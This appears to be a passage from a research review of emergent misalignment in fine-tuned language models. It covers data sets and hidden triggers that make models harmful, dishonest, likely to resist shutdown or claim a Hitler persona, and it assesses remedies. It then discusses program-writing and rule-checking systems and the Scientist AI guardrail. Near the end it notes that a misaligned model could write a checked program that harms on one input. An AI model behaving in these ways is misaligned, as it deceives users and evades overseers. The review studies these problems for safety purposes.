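Other training data can affect smaller models more strongly than insecure code does. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which Qwen3-32B had a misalignment rate of about 42% after training on medical data but 0% after training on insecure code. Harmless data can also lead to harmful answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and some of its answers to unrelated questions became harmful. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

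Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest controlled comparison, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding questions on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and bad behaviour barely increased in these models. This is strong evidence that the harmful answers cause the bad behaviour, rather than fine-tuning in general. However, models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour often misbehaved in different ways, so little can be inferred about what a model has learned from its overall rate alone.

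### Small data sets and new identities

In late 2025, Betley and colleagues reported similar effects on a model's apparent identity. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained to give 19th-century bird names behaved in general as if it lived in that century.

Another of their data sets combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers about personal tastes and history that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. No single answer identified him. One gave Wagner as a favourite composer, for example, which would be true of many people. As with the distances to Paris, each answer ruled out some possibilities, and together they identified one person. The 90 answers shared an unusual format, and when a prompt asked for that format, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Without the format it behaved normally.

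Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for such cases. They collected 6,575 small data sets that read like ordinary training material but made models trained on them more likely to show one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read samples of the data predicted the side effect 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86% on the same data sets, so the effects were more predictable than the human scores suggest.

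The group deliberately searched for data sets with side effects, so the number it found does not show how often ordinary data have them. A data set also qualified if its effect was small but measurable. Such effects also occur outside experiments. Ye and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a business-skills data set used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest.

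### Is the broad rule easier to learn?

The insecure code fits both a narrow rule, "write flawed code", and a broad one, "be harmful". A model that follows the narrow rule must also represent that the harm is limited to code. If the model already has a compact representation of harmful characters from its original training, the broad rule may need fewer extra bits and smaller changes to the weights. On this account, emergent misalignment is a case of simplicity bias, where which rule is simpler depends on what the model has already learned.

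*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It reports that Soligo and colleagues found a broad solution much easier to reach than a narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution by training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They wanted a run that fitted the advice equally well but did less harm elsewhere. Apparent differences between runs shrank as they collected more answers. This is weak evidence that no narrow solution was within reach, since they changed only the step sizes and used one model and one data set.

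The timing of the effect is harder to explain. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before its other answers became significantly worse. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early could avoid a detectable effect and keep at least 90% of the skill. If the broad rule were simply easier to learn, we might expect it to appear at least as early as the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues, however, usually saw harm increase steadily as the training loss fell. Schreiber and Goldstein's tests could have missed a small early shift, which would reconcile the two findings.

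A model can learn a condition when the training data require one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful. The safe recipes had led the model to restrict its harmful answers, but not in the way a person would. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly argues that the amount of data affects which features a network tends to learn.

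*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether a model already has something like a direction for harm. Adding a particular list of numbers to the model's internal activity made 45% of its answers harmful at the most effective strength, while random lists of the same size had no effect. But a score computed from the original model did not predict which data sets would do the most harm. This experiment supports the idea that training can use an existing representation, but none of these studies measured how many bits the broad and narrow rules take.

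### Changing what the data imply

If a model infers bad intentions from its training data, adding an innocent explanation for the behaviour should weaken the inference. Suppose a well-meaning assistant would write flawed code without warning the user 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each example of flawed code multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, and both assistants would comply 90% of the time, the example leaves those odds unchanged.

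Tan and colleagues applied a similar idea called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code still learned to write it but gave far fewer harmful answers elsewhere. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaws had no such benefit. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the data less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

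These remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues compared how often models gave harmful answers to standard questions with how often they did so when the prompt resembled the training data.

| Model and training | Standard questions | Prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
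| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.41% |

Later training on ordinary chats worked best in this comparison, and GPT-4o showed almost no hidden effect after training on the legitimate requests. Inoculation had mixed results on the Hitler data. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Some made the claim even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

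Inoculation also depends on an instruction that brings out the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions meant to do this often fail, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests.

Other apparent cures may depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model bad financial advice and then good advice. About 40 good examples seemed to undo the harm, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

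### Induction or association?

A simple associative learner would apply a new habit to prompts that resemble its training prompts, without inferring anything about character or intent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this kind of generalization explains most emergent misalignment. They measured how similarly the original model represented the training prompts and 822 test prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the rate of harmful answers by an average of 52.5%.

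Li and colleagues also found no such relation between harm and distance when they instructed a model to play an evil character. This is evidence against a complete switch of character, but it is consistent with a character that appears only in some contexts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports that resemblance matters, with harm spreading more readily to the same kind of task on a new subject than to a new kind of task on the same subject.

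The correlation has limitations. Li and colleagues reported it for the layer of each model where it was strongest, although it also appeared in many other layers. For three of their four data sets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Distance predicts where a behaviour will spread, but it doesn't explain why training on flawed code should lead a model to praise Nazis. For that to happen, the model must already connect different kinds of wrongdoing, as human writing often does.

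A model can therefore become broadly harmful, or act as if it lived in the 19th century, by strengthening a pattern it already has, which requires little general-purpose induction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) is consistent with this view because it finds that earlier training can make the effects of later fine-tuning spread more widely. None of these experiments tested for learned optimisers.

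Finding the hidden facts requires more inference, because no single coin toss reveals a bias, and a model that can state the function x + 883 has probably not seen many examples of it before. But the models had already learned the geography needed to identify Paris and the arithmetic needed to write the functions in their original training. They had trouble with somewhat more complex functions, and none of the tasks required them to find a rule made of unfamiliar parts.

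## Can transformers propose hypotheses that explicit methods check, and would that be safer?

The models fine-tuned on insecure code never wrote down the rule they had learned, so researchers had to infer it from the models' answers. In a different design, the network writes its hypothesis as a program or a logical rule, and ordinary software tests it exactly on the examples. Unlike most ILP systems, the network can prioritize promising rules. A person can also read the rule before relying on it, which is the main reason to expect this design to be safer.

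### One round of the loop

Suppose three examples define a task on lists of numbers:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5 | 3 |
| 1, 4 | 1 |
| 6, 2, 9 | 6 |

A language model proposes "keep the smallest number" and writes it as a one-line Python program. An interpreter runs the program on all three inputs. The first two outputs are right, but the third is 2 instead of 6. The software adds this failure to the prompt, with the expected and actual outputs, and requests another proposal. The model now proposes "keep the first number", which passes all three examples, so the loop stops. The program can then process new lists without the model.

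The loop does not favour simpler programs, so the model might instead have patched its first idea to "keep the smallest number, unless the list starts with 6, then keep 6". This program also passes all three examples, but it turns 7, 1, 4 into 1 instead of 7.

Popper's loop rules out many programs with each failure and finds a smallest solution. When a transformer proposes the programs, a failure only adds text to the prompt, and the model could propose the same program again. But the user doesn't have to supply relations or templates, because the model can write any Python program.

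### Early tests with GPT-4

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested the loop on 100 tasks from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC task gives a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden transformation, which the solver must apply to a new grid. In the full version, GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in English, condensed them to eight, wrote eight programs for each, and revised the programs over up to three rounds of feedback.

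| Version | Tasks solved (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Predict the answer directly | 17 |
| State a hypothesis in English, then predict | 19 |
| Write programs without English hypotheses | 23 |
| English hypotheses and programs, no feedback | 24 |
| English hypotheses and programs, three rounds of feedback | 30 |
| Hypotheses written by people, programs by GPT-4, three rounds of feedback | 45 |

The version without English hypotheses apparently had no feedback either, so the fair comparison is between 23 and 24, and most of the later gain came from feedback. English hypotheses helped more on simpler tasks. On list-processing rules, direct prediction scored 31%, programs alone 59%, and programs based on English hypotheses 69%.

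GPT-4 had trouble both finding the right hypothesis and turning it into code. It wrote a correct hypothesis for only 49 of the 100 ARC tasks. Even when a person picked out the correct hypothesis, it produced a working program for 33 of those tasks. An older system with no language model, which searched a hand-designed set of grid operations, solved 43 of the same 100.

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of proposals and rounds. On list-processing tasks, GPT-4 solved 42% with one proposal and one round. Using either five proposals or three rounds raised this to about 52% or 53%, and using both raised it to 61%. Direct prediction solved 40%.

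They also removed the interpreter and asked GPT-4 to apply its own rules. On a task that involved translating invented commands into sequences of actions, its score fell from more than 80% to almost zero. This is good evidence that much of the loop's success comes from exact execution, at least for a model of that generation.

GPT-4 often patched a failed rule instead of replacing it. For example, it revised "remove the value 2" to "remove 6 if it is present, otherwise remove 2". When Qiu and colleagues corrupted one of eight examples, GPT-4 did much worse, and telling it to expect errors only partly helped. People's scores also fell with corrupted examples, but by less. The loop looks for a rule that fits every example, whereas MaxSynth can accept a rule that doesn't fit them all.

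### An ILP system as the checker

The network can also leave the search for the rule to an ILP system. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with models that accept images. Given a few labelled pictures, the model generates facts about them and proposes some rules. The software keeps only the form of each rule as a template. If the model wrongly proposes "dogs are blue", the software keeps "? are ?", which the ILP system Metagol might fill in as "cats are yellow". The model supplies the templates that Metagol users often can't provide.

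If Metagol finds no rule, the model rechecks each fact separately. If that fails, it discards a fifth of the relations, proposes new templates and tries again.

The group tested the method on pictures of simple objects, with rules such as "contains a grey sphere and a red cube". The training pictures included a misleading regularity, such as large cubes always being grey, which the test pictures did not have. All the versions in the table used Qwen-7B, a small model.

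| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model classifies pictures directly | 52% |
| The same procedure, but the model writes the final rule | 36% |
| Metagol finds the final rule | 82% |
| Popper replaces Metagol | 47% |

A third ILP system, ILASP, didn't finish within the five-minute limit. The comparison with Popper shows how much the templates matter, since the model's proposals restrict Metagol's search far more tightly. A specialised system scored 97% when pretrained on similar pictures, but only 68% without that pretraining.

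The ILP step helped much less on 400 ARC tasks. GPT-4o solved 5.3% directly, 9.3% with the structured procedure but no ILP system, and 10.3% when Metagol was added, so most of the gain came from the procedure.

Errors in the facts also remained common. On picture tasks with three relevant facts, the model omitted facts in 50% of cases, added redundant ones in 86% and stated false ones in 28%. The full procedure corrected all the false facts, but only 36% of the omissions and 25% of the redundancies. On single-rule tasks, 98% of the model's proposed rules were wrong, and the procedure corrected only about 15% of them.

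Voting may explain why the final accuracy was still 82%. Peng and colleagues ran the method on up to 60 small groups of pictures for each class and kept the most common rule. If the method finds the correct rule for 15% of 60 groups, that rule gets nine votes, which can be enough to win when the wrong rules all differ. A user with only five pictures would not have this protection against wrong rules.

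The ILP step also made better use of negative examples. In a test with rules about the content of pictures, human judges rated 38% of GPT-4o's direct answers completely correct when it was given five positive examples, but only 14% when five negative ones were added. With Metagol and all ten examples, the figure was 63%. Metagol has to find a rule that excludes every negative example, while a rule that a model writes directly may not exclude them all.

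### A network that writes the rule in one pass

The Neural Rule Inducer, which Phua trained on random logical formulas, outputs a rule for a new table without searching or revising. On 14 public data sets, it averaged 69.7% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the best method trained separately on each data set. Twelve of the sets had more features than any table in its training. On a diabetes data set, its rule that high glucose and older age together predict the disease scored 68.0%, slightly higher than any of the eight other methods.

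It was more robust to wrong labels than two conventional rule learners. When 30% of the labels were flipped, its accuracy fell from 92% to 87%, while theirs fell from 98% or more to about 70%.

It could predict accurately without finding the right rule. On artificial data, it recovered 99.5% of rules with a single condition but only 24% of rules with four alternatives of three conditions each, though its predictions remained at least 85% accurate. Someone who read one of the wrong rules as an explanation of the data would be misled.

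Phua removed three terms from the training objective, one at a time, and each removal lowered the average by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. The average before removal was 74.8%, not 69.7%, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The tests also left the architecture unchanged, so they don't show how much the statistical description of each feature contributes. An optional filter that scored each part of a rule on the examples improved recovery of artificial rules but didn't improve accuracy on the public data sets.

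### Writing a program or predicting the answer

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used ARC to compare explicit rules with direct prediction. The researchers trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same artificial puzzles. One learned to write a Python program for each puzzle, and the other learned to output the answer grid directly. The combined system ran a program if one fitted the examples and used direct prediction otherwise.

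| System | ARC validation tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 15.3% |
| Program writing, 2,048 attempts | 18.8% |
| Both | 26.5% |

The two models solved mostly different puzzles, even when the group retrained them from different random starts. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and combinations of several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for loosely defined visual patterns, which are hard to describe in code.

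*Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the first advantage to the way errors accumulate. If a network performs each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right only about 60% of the time, while a correct program makes no such errors.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports the same pattern in competition. The best entries that used only programs or only direct prediction each scored around 40%, and every top entry combined the two.

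Later systems combine them in other ways. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) generated up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle by reasoning with text, images and code. Another model then read all the reasoning and chose two answers. The system scored 72.9% on the benchmark's harder second version, compared with 54.2% for the best single model at the time. Choosing answers this way solved seven more tasks than a majority vote would have. Land also found that repeated refinement made the candidates more alike and lowered the score, which is consistent with GPT-4's tendency to patch its first idea.

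The judge is needed because many rules fit the examples but give the wrong answer on the test. But the final choice then depends on a network's evaluation, not on an explicit test. Zenil and colleagues warn that when models from the same family write and judge the proposals, a high score may mean only that their outputs agree. They expect checking to become the bottleneck because proposals are now so easy to generate.

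*Tycho* (2026) describes a system that plays the unfamiliar games in ARC's third version, which come without instructions. The system can write a program that models how a game works, test the program against everything it has seen so far, and use it to plan. It keeps testing the program as it plays, and cancels its queued moves if the game departs from the program's prediction. The system can also choose moves directly, without writing a program.

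### What explicit rules allow people to check

An explicit program allows safety checks that a network's weights don't. Anyone can see that "keep the first number" always returns a number from the input, and software can prove this for lists of every length. A user can also restrict the language, since a program made only of list operations can't send a message or delete a file, whatever its author intended. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) restricts a network working on ARC to a fixed set of operations, and the system discards proposals that are inconsistent across the examples.

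The restriction may exclude the correct rule, as any language bias can. Running Python programs without access to files or networks avoids that problem and limits what the programs can do while they run, but it does not limit the consequences of acting on their output.

A failed check may not reveal the cause of the failure. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) points out that the fault may lie in the rule, in a relation it uses, or in how the system divided the grid into objects. A logical program helps locate the fault because each intermediate step can be tested separately.

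### Do readable rules help people?

People may be able to read a rule without understanding it. In the 1980s, Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard, which he called ultra-strong machine learning. It requires that a machine be able to teach its rule to people so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested the standard in a 2018 study, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. Participants couldn't learn a relational concept from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly when given the definition that Metagol had learned. In another experiment, people's understanding depended on how complex a program was and on whether its invented concepts had meaningful names, such as "parent" rather than "new".

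Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Ai and colleagues taught people machine-learned strategies for simple two-player games. They predicted that an explanation would help only if it was simple enough to learn and saved mental effort when applied. Explanations that met both conditions improved people's play, but people given one that didn't played significantly worse than people who had learned without help.

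These experiments support the claim that explicit rules can improve human judgement, but they used small concepts and games. They didn't test whether a reader would notice a dangerous flaw in a rule, as a safety reviewer must.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious version of this design is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to give uncertainty estimates with their outputs. Neither would have a goal in the world, so a theory's probability should depend only on the evidence.

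One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's planned action would cause harm. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

A system that kept only the most probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. A system that averaged over all three would estimate it at about 5.7%, nearly all of it from theory C. If the limit were 1%, the first system would allow the action and the second would block it. Keeping only one surviving program, as Popper does, would therefore be unsuitable for a guardrail.

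Some small-scale evidence supports combining language models with explicit probabilities. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) has language models propose hypotheses in words and code, then updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. The study reports that this combination was the only tractable method that kept beliefs consistent and chose the best experiments. But the study was meant to model human reasoning and didn't test a guardrail.

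Scientist AI faces an objection that Gwern Branwen raised before the proposal, in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that systems that act will outcompete systems that only answer questions, because acting makes them more useful and helps them learn. Anyone could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying it out. The guardrail partly answers the first point, since it would work alongside agents instead of replacing them, but it doesn't address the second unless someone controls access to the predictor.

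The phrase "no goals" is also open to objection, because exact averaging over all theories is impossible. A trained network would have to approximate it, and that network could itself contain a learned optimiser. The malign prior argument, if correct, would apply even to exact averaging. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, and it can't detect a danger that none of its theories includes.

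### Where the checks stop

A program that fits every example may still be wrong on other inputs. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, about 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave the wrong answer on the test. A majority vote among fitting programs would have removed about half of these errors. These errors were accidental, but a misaligned model could write a program that fits every example and causes harm only on a particular input. A reviewer could probably spot this in a five-line program but might miss it in one of 5,000 lines.

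Rule sets can become hard to read long before that. In Phua's tests, the Neural Rule Inducer's average output had about seven alternatives with three conditions each, or more than 20 conditions in all. A reader can check each condition but may struggle to predict what the conditions do together.

Rules about the real world also depend on the system that turns raw data into facts. The rule "contains a grey sphere and a red cube" is clear, but in the picture experiments a network classified objects as grey or not. Its errors reached the rule as false or missing facts, and inspecting the rule could not reveal why the network had made them. The same would be true of a medical rule whose first condition was "the scan shows a tumour".

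A stated rule is useful for safety only if it produces the system's behaviour. An executed program always does, but a rule that a model writes beside its own prediction isn't guaranteed to. GPT-4, for example, couldn't apply the rules it had proposed. Systems that combine the two approaches meet the condition only some of the time. In the ARC experiment, the combined system used direct prediction only when no program fitted. About three in ten of its correct answers came this way, with no rule to inspect.
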